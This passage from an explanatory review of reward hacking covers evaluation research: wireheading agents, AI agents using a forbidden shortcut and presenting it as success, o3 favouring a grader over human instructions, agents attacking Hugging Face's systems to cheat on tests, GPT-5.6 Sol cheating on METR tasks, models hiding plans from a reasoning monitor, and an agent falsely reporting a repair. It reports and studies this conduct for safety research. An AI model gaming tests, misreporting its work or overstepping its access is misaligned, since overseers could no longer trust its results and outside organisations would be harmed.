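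Metoyer distinguishes "farming", such as repeatedly dropping and picking up the key to relieve a need, from wireheading, which resets the needs directly. A run is classed as frequent wireheading if it averages more than five resets per episode, and all 80 runs did. But an agent acting at random would reset its needs about 91 times in a full-length episode, and in two of the four settings the trained agents used the reset less often than a random agent would. Metoyer therefore warns that the label mostly reflects how long the episodes lasted.

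### What models write about their shortcuts

Prasad and colleagues tested seven AI agents on data-analysis tasks that contained an optional shortcut. In one task, many records came from the same source, such as a user or a device, and each source had its own offset b:

$$y=\beta^\top x+b_{\text{source}}+\text{noise}$$

The agent could learn the general relationship between the features x and the outcome y, or look up a source's past average. The lookup did well on a public test with the same sources but failed on a hidden test with new ones. Two model judges labelled 82.5% of the runs on this task as reward hacking, and 57.1% of the runs across all three tasks.

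Whether the lookup is cheating depends on the purpose of the predictions. A company predicting its existing customers' behaviour should use their past averages. Under the standard instructions, the agents only had to minimise error without using the test answers directly. A second version also ruled out gains from overlapping sources and similar shortcuts, which answers most of the objection that the lookup could be legitimate. Under that version, the overall rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

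Another model then examined what the agents had written in the 681 runs that both judges had labelled as hacks:

| What the agent wrote | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 16.6% |
| Mentioned only general concerns about overfitting | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness, or left no usable text | 7.6% |

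An agent that called its method invalid and submitted the solution anyway had some grasp of the difference between a better solution and a better score, but did not act on it. In 238 matched pairs of runs in which the agent hacked under both versions of the instructions, the stricter version raised the share of agents that questioned their method from 9.7% to 26.5%. Those agents described the shortcut more accurately but still used it. The stricter instructions named the kinds of shortcut to avoid, so these were fairly clear cases. Recognizing one doesn't show that a model could classify a less clear case, such as a dome over a barometer.

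The absence of such remarks is weak evidence too. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) examined the reasoning behind confirmed hacks by four small models. The two Qwen models acknowledged the hack in about 70% of cases, while the Llama and Gemma models almost never did. Developers can also accidentally make reasoning less informative. Rogero cites research in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to conceal their plans but continued to hack.

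A study of o3, which can reason about a grader, unlike the coin-collecting agent, comes closer to testing what a model pursues. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users, developers and the grader preferred, then tested it when human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. This supports Cohen and colleagues' concern in at least one capable system, but doesn't show that every training process has the same result.

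Behaviour aimed at a score can also affect systems outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other organisations. Rogero reports that the agents were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR needs a rule about cheating to calculate a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). It defined cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed, such as extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer.

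| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The way METR counts cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and succeeds by cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so these results would put the model's time horizon below, at or above this length, respectively.

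The first rule, METR's standard one, may underestimate a model that cheated on tasks it could have completed honestly. The second rule, discarding the attempts, avoids this, but it left METR with no data on several long tasks. It also makes a model look better if the model tends to cheat on tasks it can't otherwise do. The third rule counts finding an exploit as doing the task, so it is a poor guide to whether an employer can rely on the model's work. But finding exploits is a real ability, and someone worried about attacks on computer systems would want to measure it.

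The two higher estimates also exceed the range the tests can measure. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

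### How far judges agree

METR's three rules apply after someone has decided which attempts were cheating. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test in which agents repair faults in a running software service, shows how much that decision can vary. Four language models judged the same 2,272 runs:

| Judge | Suspicious | Clear exploit | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% |
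| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.4% | 1.0% | 28.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.1% | 3.2% | 68.3% |

The usual measure of agreement between two judges is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

P_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Opus 5 and Astra chose the same category in 44.4% of runs. They would have agreed in about 36.7% of runs by chance, so their kappa is only 0.12. The highest kappa for any pair was 0.67.

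Judges can agree about which runs are worse but disagree about how bad a run must be to count as suspicious. Opus 5.5 and Astra had a kappa of 0.20, but the correlation between their rankings of the runs was 0.85, so much of their disagreement seems to be about the threshold. The comparison doesn't show which judge was right. It also leaves out about 700 of the original 3,000 runs, almost all because at least one judge refused to assess them.

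Agreement was much higher in Prasad and colleagues' experiment, where the two main judges had a kappa of 0.87. The judges had detailed definitions and could see how each solution performed on the hidden test. They were also told how to treat a borderline case: an agent that consulted the forbidden test answers while exploring was not reward hacking unless the submitted solution benefited. But kappa fell to 0.52 on a task whose labels were random coin flips. No honest method could consistently beat 50% on that task, and the judges disagreed about how large a gain could be due to luck.

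Models that agree closely can still be wrong. The same researchers compared the judges with people on a small set of deliberately difficult runs. The human label differed in five of the 23 usable cases where both models agreed. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found a kappa of 0.81 among its three best models, about the same as the 0.80 between repeated runs of a single model. But the models shared a weakness, often clearing a hack because the user in the conversation had accepted the solution, even if only because the user hadn't noticed the hack.

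Agreement with people also depends on what the judges are labelling. In the study of hacks by small models, GPT-5.5 and a human annotator agreed on whether the reasoning was deceptive in 87.3% of 150 cases (kappa 0.70). The annotator labelled 24.0% of these cases deceptive, while GPT-5.5 labelled 35.4% deceptive in the full set of 491 hacks they were drawn from. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash's labels with people's for several kinds of rule-breaking by coding agents. Kappa was 0.85 for improper reading of files but close to zero for two other kinds.

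A kappa near zero can be misleading when violations are rare. If a person and a model each flag one of the same 100 runs, but not the same one, they agree on 98 runs, yet kappa is about −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes its lowest values partly to this effect, and adds that the judges had most trouble with very long records of an agent's work.

A report can be hard to classify even when everyone agrees it is false. *Incident-Arena* describes a test in which a hidden process restored a database fault about once per second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. Each time, it had first made a test entry that succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned. The researchers classify these false reports as overconfident because the agent's own check had given it some reason to think the repair had worked.
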